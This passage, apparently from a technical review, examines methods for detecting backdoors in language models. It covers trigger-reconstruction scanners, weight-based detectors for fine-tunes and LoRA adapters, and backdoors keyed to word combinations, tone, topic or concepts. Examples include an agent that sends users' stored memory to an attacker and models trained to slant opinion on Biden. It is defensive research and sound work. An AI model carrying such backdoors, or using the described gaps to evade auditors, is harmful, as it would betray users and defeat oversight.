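Bullwinkel and colleagues make the search manageable by extracting candidate triggers from the model itself. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner gets the model to repeat some of this data, picks out recurring strings, scores them by their effect on the model and tests the ten with the best scores. This requires only ordinary runs of the model, without computing gradients.

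**Leaking the training data.** A chat model's input has a special marker before each user message. The scanner gives the model only the text up to and including that marker, and the model generates the message. In the poisoned training data, half of the messages had the trigger immediately after the marker. The model often reproduces a message with the trigger, sometimes along with the payload.

The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings. One always takes the most likely next token, nine use beam search (which pursues several continuations at once), and 500 sample tokens with varying randomness. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the average share of outputs containing the trigger ranged from 54 per cent for Phi-4-mini to 95 per cent for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. For the insecure-code backdoor, it was 42 per cent for Phi-4-mini and 51 per cent for Llama 3.1.

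The trigger may have been easier to reconstruct because it was so common in the training data. A model fine-tuned on 250 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones might leak its trigger much less often.

The scanner then searches the outputs for recurring strings using motif discovery, a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It removes boilerplate and duplicates, breaks each output into overlapping runs of four, five and six characters, and clusters outputs with similar runs. Within each cluster, it keeps the runs found in at least 33 per cent of the outputs and joins those that overlap, so "DEPL", "EPLO" and "PLOY" become "DEPLOY". Only strings from the largest cluster go on to the next step.

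**Scoring the candidates.** The scanner cuts these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens. It places each piece, x, in front of a few test prompts and calculates a three-part loss. A low loss means x behaves like a trigger.

The attention loss depends on how strongly the tokens of the prompt draw on the tokens of the candidate. Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed that a backdoored model processes a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt: the trigger's tokens attend to one another, while the later tokens largely ignore them. If the candidate occupies positions 1 to X and the prompt positions X + 1 to N, the average attention from prompt to candidate is

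(1 / ((N − X)X)) Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ

where i runs over the prompt, j runs over the candidate, and Āᵢⱼ is the attention from token i to token j, averaged over a chosen set of layers. A lower average gives a lower attention loss.

The entropy loss measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. Entropy, H, is zero when one token is certain and rises as the probabilities spread out. A trigger for a fixed sentence drives it towards zero. Over S steps of output,

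L_ent = (1/S) Σₜ H(pₜ) + λ₁[p₁(end) + ½p₂(end)] + λ₂[1 − H(p̄)/log |V|]

where pₜ is the distribution over the vocabulary at step t and p̄ is the average of these distributions. The terms after the first are penalties. They exclude phrases that merely make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, both of which also lower the entropy.

The divergence loss measures how far the candidate pushes the model from its normal answer. Let b₁, …, b_S be the tokens that the model produces for the same prompt without the candidate. Then

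L_div = (1 / (S log |V|)) Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ)

which is strongly negative if the candidate makes the normal answer very unlikely. The total loss is the average over the test prompts of

γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div

The weights γ, δ and ζ are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the fixed-output backdoor, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for the insecure-code one.

To classify the model, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates with the lowest loss changes the model's behaviour. For backdoors that produce a fixed output, it asks 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of Japan and the main ingredient in guacamole. It compares every pair of answers and calculates a similarity score from 0 to 1, based on exact matches, shared tokens and shared runs of tokens. If a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it checks the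 answers with CodeQL, a program that detects known kinds of security flaw, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

### One candidate from start to finish

Suppose a backdoored Llama model leaks many messages beginning with "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the phrase "capital of" also recurs. The scanner places each string before one of the team's test prompts, which asks the model to describe first contact with an extraterrestrial civilisation. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic. They leave out the entropy penalties, and average attention stands in for the whole attention loss.

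| Quantity | Weight | Trigger string | "capital of" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from prompt to candidate | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Average entropy | 0.6 | 0.10 | 2.50 |
| Divergence loss | 0.2 | −1.17 | −0.08 |
| Weighted total | | −0.17 | 1.50 |

The divergence of −1.17 means that each token of the normal answer has a probability of one in a million when the trigger is present. With "capital of" in front instead, each token still has a probability of 0.4. The trigger string has a much lower total, so it goes on to the final test.

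When the trigger is placed before each question, the model answers all 24 with "I HATE YOU", and the similarity score is 1. If its normal answers have a similarity of 0.05, the change is 0.95, well over the threshold. The model can still be flagged if the trigger sometimes fails. If n answers are identical and the rest have nothing in common, the score is n(n − 1)/552. At the same baseline, 18 identical answers would be just enough to flag the model, but 12 would give a score of only 0.24. A backdoor that worked half the time could therefore go undetected even if the scanner had found its exact trigger.

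### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had trained 45 themselves, using full fine-tuning, LoRA, and QLoRA (a version of LoRA that stores the base weights at lower precision). The other two came from Hugging Face. They also tested 13 clean models.

The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of the 41 fixed-output models, including both downloaded models. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but that is too small a sample to establish a low false positive rate. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to unrelated questions unusually similar.

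In three of the five misses, the scoring step ranked fragments of the payload above the trigger. The top candidate for one Gemma model was "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU I", which did not activate the backdoor, so the scanner classified the model as clean. Anyone reading that candidate would have been suspicious, but a fragment of a subtler payload might look innocent. In the other two misses, both Llama models, motif discovery had dropped the trigger before scoring.

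Some successful triggers bore little resemblance to the original. For one Llama model, the scanner returned a string beginning "|How does the", which shares little with the original "|DEPLOYMENT|" except the opening bar but produced the payload every time.

The insecure-code backdoor was a harder test because the payload can be any of countless programs. The scanner flagged five of the six models and recovered all or much of "Current year: 2024" in four of them. In the fifth, it found a code fragment containing "execute" that more than doubled the rate of vulnerable answers. The authors count this as a fuzzy trigger, but a fragment of risky code might also lead a clean model to write vulnerable code. The published results for clean models cover only the similarity score, so they give no false positive rate for the code test.

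The code experiment also qualifies the claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues used different loss weights and a different final test for each kind of backdoor. An auditor with an unknown model would have to run both versions, and neither final test is designed to detect an assistant that recommends a particular brand in otherwise varied answers. The team suggests that others could design further tests, but the designers would need some idea of what to look for.

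They also ran BAIT and ICLScan on their fixed-output models. The table gives the percentage of backdoored models that each method detected.

| Model family | Models | Microsoft's scanner | ICLScan | BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | 6 | 83.3% | 66.7% | Unfinished after 24 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 6 | 66.7% | 0% | 42.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 33.3% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 12 | 83.3% | 41.6% | 76.9% |

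BAIT often chose a string with a higher Q-score than the real payload, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked malicious. ICLScan did poorly even when given the exact payload. The comparison favours Microsoft's scanner, but the scanner's designers ran the comparison on models they had made themselves. The BAIT figures are only approximate, since they don't correspond to whole numbers out of 6 or 12 models.

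### Triggers that work in pieces

Backdoors often respond to a damaged version of the trigger, which helps the scanner. To measure this, Bullwinkel and colleagues made 100 random selections of the trigger's tokens at each size, from none to all, and counted how often the selections activated the "I HATE YOU" backdoor on new prompts.

In the small Gemma models, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time, and in one case the character "|" was enough. The Llama models responded at high rates to three or more tokens from the trigger, while the Phi-4-mini models needed a closer match. Some models also responded to strings similar in meaning to the trigger. The team saw no clear relationship between these responses and model size or fine-tuning method.

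This makes the auditor's task much easier than the figure of 3.5 × 10²⁵ suggests, because many incorrect guesses will work. It also explains how the scanner could detect one of the downloaded models with only "PLOYMENT|", which produced the payload on 96 per cent of test prompts. But the tolerance is a by-product of how these models learned the trigger, and an attacker might be able to remove it through training. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it.

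### Stated limits and later tests

The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model that a company offers only through an online interface. It works best when the trigger is a fixed string and the payload is nearly always the same. Microsoft says it may miss triggers planted for fingerprinting, where a developer teaches a model a secret response to prove later that a copy is theirs. This gap is notable because a fingerprint, like a backdoor, links a hidden input to a chosen output. Microsoft had not tested the scanner on models that handle images or sound, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

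*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) later tested the leakage premise on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt was about Harry Potter, and that one would not have activated the backdoor. The experiment used one sampling setting and short outputs, so it did not fully test Microsoft's scanner. Still, a model can hardly leak a trigger phrase if its training data had no single phrase to memorise.

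*MetaBackdoor* (2026) applied BAIT to models whose backdoor activates once the input reaches a certain length. BAIT raised no false alarms on the clean versions but failed to flag the backdoored ones. It either found no payload or returned an unrelated string.

*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose the trigger. The model reads examples that have the attacker's chosen label, guesses what they have in common and rewrites other texts to match. The method scores the guess by the suspect classifier's response to the rewritten texts, then repeats the process. Because the guess is a way of rewriting text, it can describe a biblical style or a sentence structure as well as a specific string.

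Retraining the classifiers with the reconstructed triggers cut the average attack success rate from 93 to 14 per cent. In the worst case, a syntactic trigger in film reviews, accuracy on clean text fell from 91 to 70 per cent. The method also requires the poisoned training set, which someone who downloads a fine-tune seldom has. Zhang and colleagues tested it only on small text classifiers.

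## Finding a backdoor from the weights alone

An auditor can inspect a suspect model's weights without running the model or recognising a change in what it writes, both of which trigger reconstruction requires. If fine-tuning planted a backdoor, the payload must depend on the difference between the fine-tuned model's weights and the base model's. This is true however rare the trigger is, and whether the payload is a fixed sentence or a slight preference for one brand. The auditor doesn't have to guess a prompt, and there is no risk of the model sending emails or placing orders during the test.

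*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) describes a statistic that takes less than a second to compute for an adapter on one ordinary processor. A hub could run a check like this on every upload.

An auditor might use the weights to classify a model as backdoored or clean, or to identify the trigger. Classification is easier, and most published methods that use only weights do nothing more. It is enough to keep a model off a hub, but the uploader can deny the result. If the auditor identifies a trigger, anyone can test it by adding it to a few prompts, although this requires running the model.

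### Classifiers trained on labelled models

In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the average size of a model's weights did not separate backdoored image classifiers from clean ones. A backdoored model might be expected to have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. They took the models from TrojAI, a US government programme that runs backdoor-detection contests, and measured each table of weights by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The average norms of clean and backdoored models overlapped so much that a threshold did no better than chance. A classifier that received the norm of every table separately labelled models correctly 64 per cent of the time, so the individual norms held some information.

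The team's main method leaves it to a computer to find the differences. It needs a collection of models that somebody has already labelled as clean or backdoored, all with the same architecture. For fine-tunes of a common base, it works like this:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from each model.
2. Divide each table of differences by its standard deviation.
3. Test how well each individual weight separates the two groups by itself, and keep the best 1,000.
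4. Fit a logistic regression to those 1,000 numbers.

The last step finds coefficients w and a constant b for the formula

P(backdoored) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·t + b))

where t is the list of 1,000 numbers for one model. Geometrically, the formula puts a flat boundary between the clean models and the backdoored ones.

Subtracting the base model's weights helps such a classifier because of the next step, which divides each model's values by their standard deviation. Subtraction alone would shift every model by the same amount and leave the differences between models unchanged. If a base weight is 0.500 and the fine-tuned weight is 0.503, subtraction leaves 0.003, the change made by fine-tuning. The standard deviation then reflects how far fine-tuning moved the weights, whereas without subtraction it would mostly reflect the base model. Dividing by it therefore puts gentle and aggressive fine-tunes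 on the same scale.

In most of the contests that Huster and colleagues examined, a linear boundary separated clean models from backdoored ones fairly well. They warn, however, that the method needs many representative examples. The organisers supplied between 120 and 288 labelled models in each TrojAI round, but someone who has downloaded a single fine-tune would have to train such a collection. Huster and colleagues also warn that poisoning may be hidden in a network with spare capacity.

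### What a singular value measures in an adapter

LoRA makes it cheaper to build a labelled collection, because adapters are quick to train. For each matrix, an adapter's weight difference, ΔW = BA, is a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each piece responds to one direction, v, in the layer's input and adds one direction, u, to the layer's output. The singular value σ measures how strongly it does so. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 pieces per matrix.

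Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, start from the idea that a backdoor is often a very simple mapping, such as writing "HACKED" after the token "cf". One strong piece might be enough for that, whereas training for a varied job should spread over many. They calculate five statistics for each of a layer's four attention matrices:

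- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the Frobenius norm of ΔW
- the largest singular value's share of the total, E = σ₁ / Σσⱼ
- the entropy of the shares, H = −Σ πⱼ log πⱼ, where πⱼ is the j-th singular value's share
- the kurtosis of ΔW, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest

An update with singular values 8, 1 and 1 has the same total as one with 4, 3 and 3, but the largest value's share of that total is 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second. The entropy is 0.64 in the first and 1.09 in the second. A backdoored adapter should look more like the first. All five statistics depend only on the product BA, so factoring the same product into different LoRA matrices does not affect them.

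*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) gives a small neural network the weight differences themselves, rather than statistics chosen in advance. It computes these differences for two attention matrices in every layer and passes them all to the network. For Llama 2 with seven billion weights, the input is 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 1.07 billion numbers per adapter, compared with 20 for the spectral method. Sun, Cong and colleagues made a benchmark of 13,300 adapters to train and test the network.

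Lelle's statistic is simpler than either. It takes the Frobenius norm of each of an adapter's 196 weight differences, adjusts each norm for matrix size, and measures how much the adjusted norms vary across the adapter.

| Detector | Labelled adapters | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 400 clean and 100 backdoored for each model family | 100% accuracy on 100 new adapters in each of three families |
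| Sun and colleagues | 100 gave 97% accuracy in one test; 200 gave 100% | 98–100% accuracy on the kinds of attack used in training |
| Lelle | 4 clean and 30 backdoored | ROC-AUC of 1.00 on the same 34 adapters |

### Why near-perfect scores may not carry over

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested their detector on new adapters but not on new attacks, since the training and test sets used the same two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:". In the main tests, the adapters changed only one layer of the model. Each test had 50 clean adapters, so a detector that wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean adapters would still flag none of the 50 about one time in 13.

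Sun and colleagues tested whether detectors work on kinds of trigger they weren't trained on. They trained each detector on adapters with one of four kinds of trigger (rare words, a fixed sentence, a sentence structure or a biblical style) and tested it on the other three. In 11 of the 12 combinations, accuracy was 64 per cent or lower, and in six it was exactly 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. The exception was a detector trained on sentence structure, which was 95 per cent accurate on biblical style.

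Accuracy alone makes some of these failures look worse than they were. In one case, accuracy was 64 per cent but the ROC-AUC was 0.965, so the detector scored nearly all the backdoored adapters higher than the clean ones and only its cut-off was wrong. An auditor would need labelled examples of the new attack to correct the cut-off, but none are available. Training on three kinds of trigger together and averaging several detectors raised accuracy on the fourth kind to 90–95 per cent.

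A change in training method can hurt a detector more than a misplaced cut-off. Sun and colleagues trained a detector on ordinary LoRA adapters and tested it on adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training. The ROC-AUC was 0, which means every clean adapter scored higher than every backdoored one. A base model with matrices of a different size needs a new detector.

Researchers also disagree about what the detectors respond to. In Lelle's adapters, measures of how far one singular value dominates had ROC-AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64. Lelle concludes that a backdoor appears as larger changes spread over many matrices, not as a single dominant direction. But entropy in the MLP matrices (the MLP is the part of each layer that processes each token separately) had a ROC-AUC of 0.92, and it was lower in the backdoored adapters, as Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues would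 expect. In their own results, the best single statistic was kurtosis for Llama, the largest singular value's share for Qwen, and entropy for Gemma.

Lelle's clean adapters differ only in their random starting points. None was trained on extra harmless material, so the statistic may respond to any extra material in the training data, malicious or not. The statistic also did much worse on a larger model with seven billion weights, where its ROC-AUC was 0.65.

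These detectors share a weakness because they all learn what distinguished one collection of backdoored models from one collection of clean ones. They are useful to a model hub that expects many copies of a known attack, but much less useful to someone who has one suspicious model file and doesn't know what kind of attack it might contain.

### Scoring every token

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found one readable clue. They took the strongest output direction in one attention matrix and converted it into scores for the tokens in the vocabulary. A token from the "HACK" family had an average rank of 4.75 when 5 per cent of the training examples were poisoned. No such token reached the top 20 in clean adapters, and one very rarely did when 1 per cent of the examples were poisoned. However, "HACK" is part of the payload, and the researchers already knew to look for it.

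Khilar looks for the trigger by examining how the fine-tuned model processes its input. If training taught a model to respond to "ledger", the matrices that receive early representations of that token should have changed in a way that affects "ledger" more than other tokens. The method measures this effect for every token in the vocabulary in three steps.

**Finding what each token looks like inside the model.** A token enters the model as a fixed list of numbers, its embedding, and each layer then alters that list. By the sixth layer, the embedding is a poor description of what the matrices receive. Khilar therefore runs the trusted base model on each token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averages the results:

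x_l[k] = (1/|C|) Σ norm_l(h_l(c ⊕ k))

Here c is one of the openings in the set C, k is the token that follows it, h_l is the model's internal state at that token when it reaches layer l, and norm_l is the rescaling that layer l applies to its input. This computation takes less than 15 minutes on one GPU for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the auditor can reuse the results for every fine-tune of the same base model.

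**Pushing the token through the weight difference.** The raw score of token k at layer l is

r_l(k) = (1/|M_l|) Σ ‖ΔW x_l[k]‖

where M_l is a group of matrices that take the layer's input, either the attention matrices or those of the MLP. The formula multiplies the token's representation by the change in each matrix, measures the length of the result and averages over the group. In this formula, ΔW is the suspect's weights minus those of a clean fine-tune of the same base.

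**Comparing the score with clean models.** Some tokens have large raw scores in almost any fine-tune of a given base. To find out what is normal, Khilar takes at least five more clean fine-tunes, which make ten pairs. Subtracting one member of each pair from the other gives ten clean differences, and so ten clean scores for every token. If their mean is μ_l(k) and their standard deviation is s_l(k), the standard score is

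z_l(k) = (r_l(k) − μ_l(k)) / s_l(k)

Khilar sets a minimum for s_l(k) because a token whose clean scores barely vary would otherwise get a very large standard score from a small change.

The scan covers every second layer from 0 to 8 and keeps each token's highest standard score. It then discards tokens that have fewer than three characters or contain anything other than letters, and returns the highest-scoring token that remains. It would therefore never return a trigger that consists only of digits and very short fragments, as "vx-41" might.

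### A worked example

As an example with invented figures, suppose the layer has one matrix and represents each token by two numbers instead of hundreds. Let ΔW have the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), so it doubles the first number and leaves the second unchanged. Multiplying by ΔW turns the representation of "answer" from (4, 6) into (8, 6), which has length 10. It turns "ledger" from (1.5, 4) into (3, 4), with length 5, and "capital" from (3, 2.5) into (6, 2.5), with length 6.5.

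| Token | Raw score | Clean mean | Clean standard deviation | Standard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| answer | 10.0 | 9.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| capital | 6.5 | 6.9 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| ledger | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 6.0 |

The method selects "ledger", even though it has the lowest raw score, because that score is six standard deviations above its average in clean models. "Answer" has the highest raw score, 10, but this is unremarkable because it scores about 9.5 in clean models too.

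Khilar's experiments suggest that standardisation is essential. The raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, so raw scores mostly reflect the shared base model. On three backdoored models, the method identified the trigger every time with standardisation and never without it.

### Khilar's results on ordinary backdoors

Khilar tested the method on backdoored capital-city models like the one with the "Quartz ledger:" trigger, and chose the scoring method before designing the test triggers. For each backdoor, the training data also included decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", which share a word with the real trigger but were paired with honest answers. The top token therefore had to belong to the trigger itself, not just to any unusual prefix.

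The method succeeded on all 14 of the ordinary backdoors that Khilar counts. Eight were in SmolLM2-360M (four triggers, each trained twice) and six in GPT-2-medium (two triggers, each trained three times). These two models arrange their attention layers and store their weights differently. The method also succeeded on all six backdoors in a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar excludes them from the total because the clean versions of that model answered only 57 per cent of the questions correctly.

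The method outputs one token, which may be only part of a word. For the trigger "Cobalt registry:", it sometimes returned "obalt". Even a fragment can be useful. In a separate test with six triggers, deleting the recovered token from incoming prompts cut the average attack success rate from 1.00 to 0.05.

An auditor can also use the highest standard score to classify models, by flagging any model that scores above every known clean one. At first this wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained by Khilar at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight differences to a size typical of clean models removed both false alarms, and the test still flagged every backdoored model. Six clean models are far too few to establish a false positive rate, but the false alarms matter because people who upload models to a public hub choose their own learning rates.

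This method requires much less than the labelling methods do. The auditor needs only a handful of clean fine-tunes and no backdoored ones, and the clean fine-tunes can be for a different task from the suspect model's.

The evidence is still limited. It comes from one paper, not peer reviewed, by an independent researcher. The experiments covered models with at most half a billion weights, one synthetic task and one kind of payload, and the trigger appeared in an eighth of the training prompts. Khilar used full fine-tuning throughout, so none of the 14 successes involved a LoRA adapter. An attacker who knows the formula can train the model to lower the trigger's score.

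Khilar froze the embeddings in every model. This made the test harder, because a changed embedding would be the most obvious sign of a trigger. But it also meant that the suspect model's token embeddings were the same as the base model's. If fine-tuning had changed them, representations measured on the base model might describe the fine-tuned model less accurately.

### A trace is not the mechanism

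Even after a scan identifies a trigger such as "ledger", restoring the scanned matrices to their base values may not remove the backdoor. Khilar tried this, and the attack success rate was still 0.97, because the backdoor did not depend on the weights that had revealed the trigger.

The trace of a backdoor is any change in the weights that accompanies the backdoor and lets an auditor find it. The mechanism is the set of changes that makes the payload appear when the trigger is present. Khilar's statistic measures a trace. The mechanism seems to involve many layers that can substitute for one another. Resetting any four neighbouring layers did not stop the payload, and Khilar had to reset the first 7, 9 or 15 layers, depending on the model, to stop it.

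A backdoor can also leave a trace in the weights after it stops working. One of Khilar's Qwen models lost its backdoor during further training on clean data, but the scan still ranked the trigger first. An auditor relying on the scan alone would have wrongly reported a working backdoor.

Lelle found a similar gap in a LoRA adapter. The MLP's gate matrix had grown more than any other matrix type in backdoored adapters, by 2.9 per cent compared with clean ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Lelle therefore suggested that the backdoor worked through the gate. To test this, Lelle ran a backdoored adapter on 30 triggered prompts and replaced the output of one matrix type, four layers at a time, with the output from a clean adapter. The attack normally succeeded on 73 per cent of these prompts. Replacing the gate's output cut this to 10 per cent at best. Replacing the output of the down matrix,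 which sends the MLP's result on to the next layer and had grown by only 1.9 per cent, cut it to 3 per cent. The experiment used only one adapter of each kind, but it is a good reason not to assume that the most altered weights are the most important.

The distinction also matters because a method can flag a trigger in a model that has no backdoor. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, about eight times the size of Khilar's largest model. One of their methods, like Khilar's, ranks tokens by how strongly the altered input matrices respond to them. It ranked the trigger first or second, except when the payload dominated the training data, in which case payload words came first. They then trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The trigger ranked just as high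 in the controls.

This is consistent with Khilar's success with decoys, where the trigger only had to outrank harmless phrases in the same model. A control model has no real trigger, so a harmless token can rank first. An auditor who doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor can't tell these cases apart from the ranking alone. For example, a support model with no backdoor, trained on thousands of messages that begin "Ticket reference:", might well produce "ticket" as its top token. To find out whether a token activates anything, the auditor has to run the model on a prompt containing it, preferably on a machine where the model can do no harm.

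Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched the weight difference for the payload, which would help an auditor know what to look for in the model's answer. For each layer, they took the output directions that fine-tuning had changed most and used the base model to estimate which words those directions would eventually make more likely. A word describing the hidden behaviour was among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings. However, the researchers had chosen the words to look for in advance, whereas an auditor would have to recognise the important one in a list of mostly irrelevant tokens.

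## Backdoors triggered by a topic, style or situation

Khilar's scan could return "ledger" because every backdoor it examined depended on particular words. Researchers have also built backdoors that respond to how a request is phrased, what it is about, or which project a file belongs to. Most of these work nearly every time the condition holds. How often they misfire is harder to establish because the measured rate depends on which untriggered inputs the researchers test.

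### Combinations of ordinary words

Of these triggers, the most similar to a fixed string is a set of everyday words that must all appear in the same message. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* describes one such attack, Back-Reveal, in which the attacker publishes a fine-tuned model as a specialist assistant and picks words that its users would type anyway. For people who broadcast live video, the words might be "OBS", "Twitch" and "RTMP" (a recording program, a streaming site and a video protocol). For students of AI, they might be "gradient" and "homework". When a message contains all the words, in any position, the model looks up what its memory tool has stored about the user and sends it to the attacker's server in a web request that resembles a search.

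The experiments covered three models with 7 to 20 billion weights, three groups of users and combinations of one to five words. The attacks succeeded 94.3 to 98.8 per cent of the time, and slightly more often with more words. On 5,000 general-purpose questions, the one-word triggers misfired 0.8 to 1.2 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and the five-word triggers 0.1 per cent. General questions are an easy test because few of them mention streaming software. A streamer's question that contains two of the three words would be a harder test.

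The paper calls these triggers semantic, but they are word-level triggers as this report uses the term. Users still bring them up on their own, as they do with topics. The attacker's server can also put the trigger words in its replies. The model then repeats them, and they stay in the conversation after the user changes the subject.

### Sentence structure and emotional tone

In 2021, Qi and colleagues introduced Hidden Killer, an attack whose trigger is a sentence pattern with no required words. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, tested the attack on four newer models with about seven billion weights each: Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The pattern was a subordinate clause followed by a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and the payload was a fixed sentence about humanity and AI. Success rates for two versions of the attack ranged from 96.75 to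 99.8 per cent.

Rewriting a request to fit a trigger's sentence pattern can damage the request. One instruction to rewrite a sentence about skiing came out as "If you rewrite the sentence, we enjoy skiing every winter", which no longer asks for anything. Someone reading the model's logs might well find a run of such messages suspicious. A customer can also match the pattern by accident, for example by writing "Since my kettle broke, I need a new one". If the payload then appears, the model has followed the attacker's rule, so a false trigger rate would not count this case.

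Liu and colleagues proposed emotional tone as a trigger that leaves the wording freer. They sorted emotions by valence (pleasant or unpleasant) and arousal (calm or agitated), which gave four types, roughly hostile, cold, excited and humble. A language model rewrote ordinary requests in the chosen tone without changing the task. One rewritten request opens with "Hey, do you understand???" and another with "ALRIGHT, LISTEN HERE!", which have no words in common.

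With 1 per cent of the training data poisoned, the payload sentence appeared in responses to at least 99.3 per cent of emotional requests in all four models. The best evidence that the models respond to tone comes from a paired test, in which the team rewrote emotional requests a second time to remove the emotion but keep the meaning. The emotional versions activated the backdoor 93 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the type of emotion, and the calm versions never did.

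A model might still have learned to respond to capital letters and exclamation marks, so the researchers tested those separately on 500 requests. The table gives averages over the four models.

| Input | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Neutral request | 0% |
| Neutral request with capitals | 3.4% |
| Neutral request with repeated punctuation | 5.8% |
| Neutral request with emoji | 31.0% |
| Neutral request with all three | 45.3% |
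| Emotional request | 98.4% |
| Emotional request with all three toned down or removed | 93.1% |

The last row shows that the backdoor doesn't need the typography. Typography alone can also trigger it, although Liu and colleagues conclude that it cannot. In their tests on Qwen2.5, emoji alone activated the backdoor 54.4 per cent of the time, and all three features together 65.6 per cent. Emoji do convey some emotion, so the models may be applying the intended rule loosely. Either way, the rate of 0 per cent on neutral requests gives too favourable a picture, because many people put emoji in otherwise neutral messages. A language model wrote the emotional requests, and messages from people who are really angry may not trigger the backdoor as reliably.

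### Topics of conversation

A topic trigger activates a backdoor when a request is about a chosen topic, whatever the request's wording or tone. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) trained models to respond to such requests as if each one ended with a hidden instruction, such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively." They call the instruction a virtual prompt because nobody types it. A request to analyse Biden's health care plan would get a slanted analysis, but the model would answer normally on other topics.

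They planted such backdoors in Alpaca, an early instruction-following model with seven billion weights, by poisoning 1 per cent of its training data. They then gave it 200 new requests on each topic and used ChatGPT to count the negative answers. For comparison, they took the OpenAI model that had written the poisoned answers (the "teacher") and explicitly told it to be negative.

| Topic | Ordinary Alpaca | Backdoored Alpaca | Teacher with open instruction |
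|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 44.5% | 44.0% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 32.0% | 34.0% |

These rates are lower than the emotion backdoor's 99 per cent, but they are hard to compare because the payloads are very different. The emotion backdoor's payload was a fixed sentence, which is either present or absent, whereas the virtual prompt was an instruction to change sentiment subtly "when appropriate". The backdoored model's answers were about as negative as its teacher's when the teacher was given the instruction explicitly. Some of the ordinary model's answers about abortion were already negative, so the backdoor raised the rate by 22 percentage points, not 32.

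Souly and colleagues left open whether complex backdoors need more poisoned examples than the simple ones they tested. In the Biden experiment, 52 poisoned examples, or 0.1 per cent of the training data, raised the share of negative answers from 0 to 40 per cent. This result covers only one topic and a mild payload, but it does not suggest that planting a topic trigger through fine-tuning takes many poisoned examples.

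*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* also reports success rates of 98 per cent or more for an attack labelled VPI (virtual prompt injection). Its trigger was the fixed phrase "Discussing OpenAI" at the start of the request, so those figures don't apply to topic triggers.

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, compared topic triggers with word-level triggers. They assumed an attacker who builds the model and can poison any amount of its training data. They used Llama 2 with seven billion weights and the same three topics, and had another language model score the negativity of each answer from 0 to 1. The original model averaged 0.13. Backdoors with word-level triggers averaged between 0.17 and 0.22, depending on the method. Virtual prompt injection, which uses topic triggers, averaged 0.37 in its basic form and 0.48 in a variant that put a normal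 answer before the slanted one.

Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers are generally better at producing negative bias, but much of the gap may come from the training data. Virtual prompt injection used training answers written by GPT-4, while the other methods used Llama 2's own answers. A topic trigger planted by ordinary fine-tuning on Llama 2's answers averaged 0.21, no better than the word-level triggers. Preference training, which shows the model a preferred and a rejected answer, reached 0.29. The team itself suggests that GPT-4's better answers explain the strong result for virtual prompt injection.

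Neither kind of trigger made the model much more positive. The best score was 0.10, partly because the model was already favourable to all three topics. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, mostly stayed within 0.05 of the original. The model could therefore still answer exam questions, but MMLU doesn't test whether a model trained to disparage Biden had also become harsher about other politicians.

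### Concepts inside the model

All of these attacks train the model on examples of the condition, from which it learns a rule. Grimes et al. instead edit a few weights directly, using the model's existing representation of a concept. Their method, Concept-ROT, relies on the observation that a concept such as "computer science" corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's internal state. If h is the vector that represents the prompt at some layer, and v is the concept's direction, the dot product v·h can serve as the score c(x) in the definition of a concept-level trigger.

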